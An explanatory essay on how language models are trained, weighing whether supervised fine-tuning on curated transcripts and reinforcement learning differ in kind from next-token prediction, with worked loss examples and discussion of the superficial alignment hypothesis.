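# Do fine-tuning on curated transcripts and reinforcement learning differ in kind from next-token prediction?

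## How language models are trained and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Developers train them in stages. In the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. In later stages, developers train the model on chosen examples of good answers, and then use scores for the model's own answers. Critics often infer from the first stage that a language model only guesses words, and therefore cannot reason or understand. Others reply that the later stages train the model differently, so one can conclude little about the finished model from a description of the first stage.

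### Tokens and the pre-training loss

A model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text, usually a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. Given any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. To generate text of any kind, including poems, proofs and computer code, a program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

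Next-token prediction can use any text as training material, because the correct answer at each point is the token that comes next in the text. In *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, Boris the Brave splits the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" into examples in which the model must predict "cat" from "The", "sat" from "The cat", and so on. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

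Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives 0.4 to "mat", 0.3 to "floor" and 0.1 to "sofa", and spreads the rest over everything else. The text has "mat", so the loss is −ln 0.4, about 0.92. If the text had "sofa", the loss would be −ln 0.1, about 2.30. The training program then nudges the network's weights, the numbers that fix its output, in the direction that makes "mat" more probable here. If that probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. "Floor" would have made a perfectly good sentence, but it earns nothing, since the loss on each test depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. Averaged over a text of T tokens, the loss is

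$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position t and p is the model's probability for it, given all the tokens before it.

Over the last thousand steps of pre-training, the largest K2-Horizon model had an average loss of 0.98. In natural logarithms, the usual unit, that corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 0.38 for the token that came next. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.4. Grammar accounts for some of that difference, but good prediction also takes other knowledge or skills. Boris the Brave points out that predicting what follows "Nine plus nine makes" takes either arithmetic or a memory of the sum.

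### Base models

Pre-training produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine" in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). The model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes typing "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The answer is Rutherford B. Hayes, but GPT-2 continued the question as if it were the start of a sentence: "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year". When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", the continuation was a story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old letters. Given the same request, Claude wrote a poem that named Hayes in its first line, though the metre was uneven. Piper's explanation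 is that in ordinary text a question is usually not followed by its answer.

GPT-2 is a very weak model, as Piper concedes, and it fails here partly because it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert shows a much larger base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, continuing "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It correctly supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Lambert's prompt is easier for a base model than Piper's because it is already half a statement. Still, the comparison suggests that a large base model can supply the correct fact but fail to stop once it has done so.

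Base models have also changed since GPT-2. The pre-training data for K2-Horizon include instruction-following text like that used in supervised fine-tuning, along with about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text from the team's pipelines. Answers often follow questions in such a corpus. Piper's example, which fairly illustrates prediction on raw web text in 2019, is therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 base model responds to a question.

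### From base model to chatbot

Pre-training takes most of the computing power. The K2-Horizon flagship, which has 375 billion parameters (weights), was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports pre-training on 45 trillion tokens, some of which represent images.

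Mid-training keeps the same loss but changes the data. For the K2-Horizon flagship, it added about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, worked reasoning and code. The data also included agent trajectories, which are records of a model using tools over many steps, formatted as chats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more typical size of 100 to 500 billion tokens. According to the paper, mid-training prepares the model for reinforcement learning by exposing it to habits, such as checking a result or backtracking from a dead end, that reinforcement learning can then amplify.

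Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on curated transcripts, which are prompts paired with responses written or selected to show the wanted behaviour. As in pre-training, the loss is minus the log-probability of each token, though it is usually counted only on the response. SFT datasets have grown greatly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples by Lambert's count. The K2-Horizon flagship used 330 billion tokens at this stage, which is about two per cent of its pre-training total and more text than many earlier models were trained on altogether.

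In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on text it has just produced. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people, or now often other models, first pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting state. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who select preferences, but covers all of post-training in about a sentence. Most of what outsiders know about current practice comes from developers of open models.

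Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the output, either by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known one or by running tests on code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers of a coding model chose RLVR because all their training prompts allowed such a check and because noise from a learned reward model could have overwhelmed the signal. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) calls RL on tasks with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards "a standard stage of post-training".

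Developers vary this sequence in practice. The K2 Team used RL to train five copies of its flagship model on different domains, including web search, tool use and scientific reasoning. It then combined their skills in one model by merging the weights, and only afterwards applied SFT to fix weaknesses found in testing. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a series of RL stages that starts with RLVR and ends with RLHF. DeepSeek follows SFT and RL with on-policy distillation, in which the model generates text and is trained to match the probabilities that stronger or more specialised "teacher" models assign to that text.

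The line between predicting text and learning from some other signal no longer falls neatly at the end of the first stage of training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a trillion tokens of further training for the smaller model, Lightning, before any post-training. In that training, nine tenths of the weight in the main loss went to matching a larger model's probabilities and one tenth to predicting the next token.

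### The public dispute

In a June 2025 Atlantic essay, "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works", Tyler Austin Harper called language models "impressive probability gadgets" that produce writing without thinking, by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Harper concluded that they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. In *ai and the man behind the curtain*, jsr6720 quotes the passage and concedes that describing models as chaining words together statistically oversimplifies, but thinks the description captures the essential point.

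Piper replied to Harper in a column in The Argument. She argues mainly that next-token prediction describes one stage of training, and that nobody who uses ChatGPT or Claude is talking to the product of that stage alone. Instruction tuning and RL come afterwards, and she credits them with "almost all of the intelligent behavior" that people observe. If she had to describe the models in one line, she would rather call them machines that interpret a text and find the response their creators would most approve of.

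Piper adds that a chatbot can produce deliberately surprising text on request, which seems odd for a device that can only emit the most likely word. This argument is weaker than it looks, because surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for it, and a good enough predictor of dialogues would supply it. She also reports that Claude had GPT-2 running on her laptop within five minutes, while rewriting parts of a video game for her in another window. That is good evidence of ability, but it doesn't show which stage of training the ability came from.

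One commenter under the column still thought Harper was right, because a model remains a next-token predictor however much it is trained. The commenter argued that fine-tuning and the hidden instructions that companies place around a user's prompt only change which continuations are likely, and that nearly all of the information in the finished system was already in the base model.

The dispute involves two claims, one about the form of the output and one about where the information comes from. The first is true, since a model fresh from RL still computes a probability for each token, and a program still draws from those probabilities. But it implies little about what the model can do, because a device that wrote flawless proofs one token at a time would also fit the description. It is also debatable whether "predictor" is the right word after RL. Boris the Brave thinks it isn't, because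 the model is no longer trained to match a particular token. The second claim is empirical and, if true, matters a good deal. Piper says almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages, while the commenter says almost all of the information comes from the first. Neither offers a measurement, and both could be right, since a model could acquire information in the first stage and learn to use it in the later ones.

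The people who build and study these systems also disagree. Pre-training gives a model "most of its knowledge", according to *K2-Horizon*. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes post-training as a way to "elicit" the base model's abilities and then, a few sentences later in the same paragraph, as a way to extend them. Lambert prefers "elicit" for most post-training because he thinks base models set a ceiling that later work tries to reach, but he leaves open whether large-scale RL also teaches new abilities. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the division into separate learning methods is not fundamental, because suitable forms of RL fit the same loss as pre-training with different data.

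The philosophers Millière and Buckner call Harper's inference the redescription fallacy. Someone commits it by concluding, from the fact that developers pre-train a model to reduce its prediction error, that the model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in this inference. It leaves out the later training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Only the first mistake concerns fine-tuning and RL. The second would still be a mistake if models were only pre-trained, and Scott Alexander relies on a version of this second criticism in his reply to the same commenters, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, in Astral Codex Ten.

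A reader of Boris the Brave offers a more careful form of the sceptical view, suggesting that people who say "next-token predictor" know that reinforcement learning exists but think the models' weaknesses reflect the stage that takes up most of the training. The weaknesses they have in mind include skills that depend on the available training data and a better record at reproducing solutions than at inventing them. An answer has to show that the other stages do something that more next-token prediction would not have done, not just that they exist. The question is therefore whether fine-tuning on curated transcripts and reinforcement learning give a model a different kind of learning signal and, if they do, which of the limits that people infer from next-token prediction no longer hold.

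## What a difference in kind would be

"Next-token predictor" can describe the form of a model's output, the model's training objective, or the computation inside the network. Much of the disagreement between Harper and his critics comes from switching between these descriptions, because one can change without the others changing.

### Three senses of "predictor"

In the first sense, a predictor is any system that returns a probability for each possible next token, as a model still does after RL. That form stays the same however developers train the model, so Dalvi (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, prefers to call the model "a machine that outputs tokens". Dalvi compares it to a chess program that gives a probability to each possible move. A program trained on records of grandmasters' games would predict what a grandmaster would play. The probabilities from one trained on the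 results of games against itself would have the same form, but they would not be predictions of anyone's moves.

The second sense concerns the training objective. Pre-training and SFT make a model a predictor in this sense, but RL mostly does not. During next-token training, the program supplies the true text up to each point, regardless of what the model would have written. When the model generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns that critics confuse these two processes. The complaint that a model cannot take back a token it has written is about generation, so a different training objective, including RL's, would not resolve it. The paper's counterexample is about training. In a planning task, a model trained with the true text supplied can fail even on new examples of the kind it trained on. A different objective might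 fix that failure.

The third sense concerns what the network does between input and output. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. The researchers found that the network represents quantities such as its position in the line as points along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helix. Nobody could have inferred this procedure from the phrase "predicts the next token". Post-training may change these internal procedures, but more pre-training may also change them.

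### Five tests

Two kinds of training can differ in their loss formula, who produces the training text, what information the feedback contains, which model would be optimal, and what the trained model can do. They can differ in some of these ways and be the same in others.

Pre-training and SFT share a loss formula, minus the log-probability of each token. RL usually maximises something like

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

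averaged over prompts x. Here π gives the model's probability for each whole response y, r is the score, and π_ref is the model before RL. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily the developers penalise drift. Dalvi calls the score term "fundamentally different from next-token prediction", but also writes out a version of the objective with a third term, which is ordinary next-token prediction on pre-training text. An RL stage can therefore be partly prediction. The formula is a weak test in any case, since researchers have proved that some objectives that look different on paper come to the same thing.

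In pre-training and SFT, the text comes from people or other models. In RL, the model being trained writes the text, so the mistakes in it are the model's own. The feedback also differs, because a next-token loss is based on the token that should have come next, while a score of zero in RL marks a response as a failure without showing what a good one would have been.

Next-token prediction and RL can have different optimal models. Suppose that 70 per cent of the answers to some question in a corpus are wrong in the same way, and 30 per cent are right. The best next-token predictor gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, because any other split would raise its average loss. Suppose RL then uses a program that scores the right answer 1 and the wrong one 0. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best model gives the right answer a probability of 1. With the penalty,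 the optimal probabilities are the starting ones multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1, where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. The right answer's probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.76 when β is 0.5, and to about 0.98 when β is 0.2.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with right-or-wrong labels, several common RL algorithms maximize an increasing function of the probability that a sampled answer is correct. For REINFORCE, the oldest of them, the function is that probability itself, averaged over questions. For GRPO, it is close to the arcsine of the probability's square root. The algorithms weight easy and hard questions differently, but each objective is at its maximum when every answer is correct, and none rewards the model for spreading probability over several correct answers. For questions on which people's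 perspectives differ, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proposes adding a term that pulls the model's mix of perspectives towards a chosen target, so that giving the reward more weight does not by itself eliminate any of them.

A next-token predictor has to match the whole distribution of its training text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising the next-token loss produces a model whose output is statistically indistinguishable from the training text over several tokens. The ideal predictor therefore matches the distribution of passages as well as single words, and its output contains errors as often as the corpus does.

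| Test | Pre-training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss formula | Minus log-probability of each token | The same, usually on the response only | Expected score, usually with a penalty for drift |
| Source of the text | People and other models | People and other models, after selection | The model itself |
| Feedback | The right token | The right token | A score for the response given |
| Optimal model | Matches the corpus | Matches the curated responses | Favours the highest-scoring responses |
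| Abilities | Continues text, with wide knowledge | Answers in the manner of the examples; new abilities disputed | Scores higher on trained tasks; new abilities disputed |

On the first three tests, SFT is next-token prediction on better-chosen text. It changes the optimal model considerably, but only by changing the corpus. RL differs from pre-training on each of the first four tests. Some methods fall in between. In on-policy distillation, for example, the model generates the training text, as in RL, but the teacher's probabilities provide a target for every token. Whether these methods differ in kind from next-token prediction therefore depends on the test, and anyone who bases an argument on such a difference has to specify which one the argument requires.

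### The argument in premises

Piper's reply to Harper in The Argument is one public version of an argument that runs as follows.

1. Sceptics infer limits on language models from the fact that developers train them to predict the next token.
2. Developers also trained the models that people use with other signals.
3. Those signals differ in kind from next-token prediction.
4. What a model can acquire depends on the signal it learns from.
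5. So the limits inferred from next-token prediction do not carry over to the models people use.

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) gives one version of the first premise, concluding that a model has no communicative intent and no beliefs because it "just models a distribution of token sequences". The same discussion mentions that RLHF changes how models answer questions about Mao, so the conclusion doesn't come from ignorance of post-training.

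*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes the more careful, testable inference that a system trained to predict Internet text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought not to matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a probable word sequence, and 13 per cent when it was improbable. Asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97 per cent when the result was a probable sentence and 53 per cent when it was not. How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the familiar conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to use 7/5 and 31 instead, it answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2.

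The second premise is easy to establish from developers' own reports. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, already said that language models, starting with ChatGPT, used techniques that "combust the notion of pure next-word prediction". McCoy and colleagues accept that a complete analysis would include instruction tuning, but they leave it out because they conjecture that the much longer prediction phase does more to shape a model. However, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models they tested had already been through post-training, so the limits they found persisted after at least some of it.

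The third premise holds on some tests and not others, and it mostly fails for SFT. The argument must therefore rely on either RL or the claim that a better corpus is enough.

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from training the same kind of network on different signals. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) does this with transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks that involve gathering information step by step. Models rewarded for the final outcome made choices closest to those of an optimal planner that considers the whole sequence. Models rewarded for the immediate value of each step made choices closest to those of a rule that looks one step ahead. This supports the premise, although the paper compares two rewards rather than reward and prediction.

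An argument from the philosophy of function is less help here, because a thing can gain a function without gaining an ability. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds to suit children. They think WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers have hardly altered the formula for that use. Language models are like Play-Doh, they argue, because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice. That is a reasonable argument for no longer calling them mere predictors. But children could already shape the wallpaper cleaner before anyone sold it as a toy, and those who credit everything to the base model believe roughly the same of post-training,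 that it gives the model a new function but no new ability.

Even if all four premises are true, they support less than the conclusion suggests, because they undercut the sceptic's inference without showing that the limits have gone. Later training adds to the effects of earlier training, and how much it overrides them has to be measured. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured this in a preview of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had trained with RL to work through problems before answering. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks. Still, its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used many more tokens when using the second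 letters.

A similar pattern appeared in DeepSeek-R1, another early reasoning model. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that R1 decoded a cipher correctly but kept doubting its answer because the output "does not make sense in English". The accuracy figures for o1 and R1 show that RL can reduce a limitation without removing it, though they don't indicate how accurate the models of late 2026 are. McCoy and colleagues conclude that analysing any system requires considering every kind of optimisation applied to it.

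### The redescription fallacy and the levels argument

Millière and Buckner call the sceptic's inference the redescription fallacy. They object that it ignores the later training and that it treats the training objective as a full account of the system. The first objection has force only if premises two to four hold, but the second does not depend on any of them.

An earlier survey by the same two philosophers, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), defines the fallacy more broadly, without mentioning training. Someone commits it by denying that a system has some capacity simply because the system can also be described less abstractly. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. Millière and Buckner add that such an argument would be valid given evidence that a system so described inherently lacks the capacity.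 Such evidence sometimes exists. They note that complexity theory puts provable bounds on what a transformer can compute. But those bounds come from the architecture, and a model can get past some of them by writing out intermediate steps.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that "next-token prediction on broad data" covers many different tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem as well as a prediction problem, so calling it prediction doesn't show that the model solved it without logic. The paper grants that the sceptic's case is stronger for some behaviours. For example, training on people's accounts of their experiences may fully explain why a model produces such accounts, even if it has no experiences. The paper goes too far in claiming that explanations from the training objective fit any behaviour and so predict nothing, since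 McCoy and colleagues made successful predictions from the objective together with the kind of text it was applied to.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that sceptics confuse levels of optimisation. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, and it gave them brains that, on one influential theory, learn by constantly predicting sensory input. Yet a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction or the next sensation. Similarly, an AI company chose next-token prediction as the training objective, and this shaped a network that may solve arithmetic problems by actually doing the arithmetic. David Chalmers had already drawn the comparison with evolution in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), arguing that the best way to minimise prediction error may well be to develop a model of the world. If this is right, a defender of language models need not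 mention RLHF.

Alexander's argument rebuts the claim that a predictor *cannot* reason. It does not show that any particular network has learned to, and it has little force against the weaker claim that prediction tends to leave characteristic weaknesses behind. The evolutionary analogy supports that weaker claim just as well. McCoy and colleagues use it this way, pointing out that humans get back pain because they walk upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs. Alexander allows for this when he says that an AI's strengths and weaknesses depend on its own history. Rebutting the first claim therefore doesn't require an appeal to post-training, but rebutting the second does, because only further training of some kind could have reduced the tendency.

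### A corpus of correct proofs

The premises are hardest to apply where prediction and correctness coincide. If developers train a new network by next-token prediction on a corpus of only mathematical statements, each followed by a correct proof, this is plain pre-training by the first three tests, because the loss is the usual one, the text comes from outside the network, and the feedback shows the right token.

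In the fourth test, the best predictor never writes a wrong proof for a statement from the corpus, because the corpus contains only correct proofs and any probability given to a wrong one would be taken from them. It would therefore get a perfect score from a program that checks proofs, and RL that used this score as its reward could not improve the predictor. The reverse does not hold, since a model that always wrote the same correct proof of a statement would also get a perfect score but would predict badly if the corpus contained several. In the earlier example, the best predictor and the highest-scoring model differed because 70 per cent of the answers in the corpus were wrong.

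No general barrier prevents a network from learning such things from prediction. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves that even very simple next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if their training data spell out the intermediate steps. Published proofs often skip steps, though, and the failures on planning tasks in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* show that training may not reach a perfect optimum even where one exists.

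In the closest real experiment, researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of Othello moves. Millière and Buckner recount that other researchers could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and that when they altered this internal record, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Training on prediction had produced a working representation of the game, though later work suggested that the network held a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules, rather than a single consistent method.

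The proof corpus weakens both sides' arguments. The sceptic cannot argue from the loss alone that a predictor produces what is plausible rather than what is true, because that depends on the training text. The defender's third premise also loses some of its importance, because changing the corpus had the effect that changing the signal was supposed to have. Some person or program had to keep the bad proofs out, which required the same judgement of right and wrong as assigning rewards in RL, but before training instead of during it.

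Two differences remain, and both come from who produces the text. A corpus of finished proofs leaves out the mistakes, so it has no examples of noticing a mistake and going back, which an imperfect model will need to do after its first bad step. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, including the bad steps. It also needs only a statement and a checker, while next-token training can use a statement only if someone has already supplied a proof.

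## Supervised fine-tuning on curated transcripts

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers choose text worth imitating and train the network to predict it. A corpus containing only correct proofs is an extreme example of the kind of text they aim for. Most of the disagreement about this stage is over whether the network learns anything from such text beyond a way of answering.

### The loss and the mask

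Suppose a transcript of T tokens contains a user's question and an assistant's reply. The SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for the tokens of the reply and 0 for the rest. If every $m_t$ were 1, this would be the pre-training loss. Practitioners call the zeros a mask. The user's words remain in the context, so the predictions for the reply still depend on them, but training does not make the model any likelier to write such words itself. Without the mask, it would also learn to produce the kind of thing users say, which is rarely what anyone wants from an assistant.

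Developers calculate the loss in different ways. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) sums the loss over the tokens of the reply instead of averaging it, which gives longer replies more weight. When a reply includes written-out reasoning, developers usually include it in the loss. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), the loss covers the reasoning and the final answer but not the question.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a curated reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The losses are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities: 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 0.11, for a total of 3.32 nats. The third token accounts for more than two thirds of that total. It also contributes the most to the update. The network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary before converting the scores to probabilities, and the gradient pushes the correct token's score up in proportion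 to one minus its probability. The four pushes are therefore proportional to 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, so the third token accounts for just over half of their sum and the fourth for about 6%.

SFT changes a model most where the transcript differs from what the model would have written. The difference might be a polite opening, a decision to check a result, or a fact the model did not know, and the loss is computed the same way for each.

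Pre-training and fine-tuning once differed clearly in how much text they used. According to Dalvi, FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model, was fine-tuned on about 250 million tokens after pre-training on 2.49 trillion, so fine-tuning's share was about one part in ten thousand. K2-Horizon's share is two per cent, about two hundred times FLAN's.

### The judgement behind the data

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in unusual detail how they chose their training data. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 examples. For the 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, they started with the highest-scoring questions and kept each top answer only if it scored at least 10. They removed answers that were too short, too long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. They picked 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit by hand,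 because popular posts there are often jokes, and wrote 200 replies themselves in a uniform tone.

Many votes and editorial decisions went into the curated text, but none of them appears in the loss. Answers that failed the filter are absent. When training raises the probability of the chosen token, it pushes down every other token by an amount that depends only on that token's current probability. A token that would have begun a rejected answer is therefore pushed down no harder than an equally probable token that would have begun a good answer nobody collected.

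Zhou and colleagues tested their filters by training a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, with and without filtering. ChatGPT rated the filtered version's replies about half a point higher on a six-point scale of helpfulness. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, did not track the quality of LIMA's replies, so they decided when training should stop by choosing among saved versions by hand, using 50 held-out prompts.

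Selecting answers for correctness does not always improve a training set. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training sets of worked solutions. For mathematics, they generated 63,200 answers, applied various filters, and fine-tuned a model on 31,600 of those that remained. The model averaged 61.4 on maths tests when trained on answers that a GPT model had verified, and 64.8 when trained on a random selection. A possible reason is that a verifier discards more attempts at hard questions, and these may still contain many sound steps.

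Other choices mattered more. Training on the best source of coding questions gave an average score 17 points higher than training on the worst. The best "teacher", the model that writes the answers, was QwQ-32B, although DeepSeek-R1 outscored it on several tests. So the judgement in a curated corpus involves much more than judging each answer, and nobody yet seems able to say exactly what it consists of.

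### Superficial alignment

Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users. On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's replies at least as good as GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 65 per cent of the time. LIMA could also hold a coherent conversation although its fine-tuning set contained no dialogues, and adding 30 dialogues markedly improved its conversations.

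Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the effect of post-training by comparing a chat model with its base model token by token. They had the chat model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. That token came first in 77.7 per cent of positions and in the top three in 92.2 per cent. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", which structure an answer or begin a refusal. Llama-2-7b-chat was trained with RLHF as well as SFT, but two other pairs, in which the tuned model had only SFT, gave similar results.

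Lin and colleagues then tried prompting instead of fine-tuning. With a fixed prompt containing three well-styled examples, the base version of Mistral-7B performed as well as its fine-tuned version, or slightly better.

The token percentages probably understate the effect of post-training. The base model ranked each token given everything the chat model had already written, so the experiment does not show that the base model would have produced the same reply on its own. In a 300-token reply, 7.8 per cent is about 23 tokens where the two models differ, and an early difference can determine the rest of the reply.

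Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, evaluated models on tests with right answers instead of by preference. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, and accuracy in mathematics, coding and multi-step questions rose as a power of the training set size. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set, which for mathematics had 7,500 examples.

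They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on two sets of 1,000 examples each. The model trained on LIMA's examples solved 14.7 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, while the model trained on examples from GSM8K's own training set solved 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA-trained model's answers better 84.4 per cent of the time. LIMA's main judges were people, but the result still weakens the case for the hypothesis, because that case rested largely on judges' preferences.

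Fine-tuning affects facts and skills differently. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites several studies in which training a model on new knowledge during SFT made it hallucinate more. Raghavendra and colleagues, however, report that a model fine-tuned to reason learns new facts better. Part of their evidence still supports the opposite view. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's cut-off date. Before any training on those events, the base model answered 8 per cent of the direct questions correctly, and a version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions answered 32 per cent correctly. The fine-tuning data contained none of the news, so the improvement must have come from better recall or better guessing.

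Two later papers try to measure how much of post-training is superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to the final step that selects a token. By this measure, much of alignment is superficial, especially safety and the avoidance of toxic language, but some of it is not.

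Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to look only at the last step. They ask how long a program has to be, in bits, to reach a score of δ on a task T when it can use the model's weights θ:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The program P may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. If the model already holds most of what the task requires, a short program should be enough. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so each measured length is an upper bound on it. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 72.2 per cent on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. None of the pre-trained models tested had scored above 29.6 per cent without help.

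This is strong evidence that a large pre-trained model already has almost everything it needs for grade-school mathematics, but weaker evidence that post-training adds nothing. For the smaller SmolLM3, the best program using the pre-trained version scored 58.4 per cent and took up about six gigabytes. The post-trained version scored 82.8 per cent. Its post-training data included GSM8K's training questions, which may explain some of the gap. But the hypothesis as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it allows for such a gap, since it claims only that small programs can reach high scores on many hard tasks. That claim is more defensible than LIMA's original wording, but also considerably weaker.

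### Long reasoning traces

LIMA's transcripts showed finished answers. Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many developers have instead fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning traces, in which a teacher model works through a problem at length, checks its steps and abandons approaches that fail. According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), SFT on such traces can by itself produce competitive small reasoning models.

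*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger gains. The table compares its results with those of Guha and colleagues. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The coding scores come from different editions of the same benchmark.

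| | Guha and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
| Traces | 1.2 million | 448,000 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 → 53.3 | 47.4 → 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.3 → 51.7 | 35.1 → 67.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 → 53.7 | 62.5 → 68.4 |

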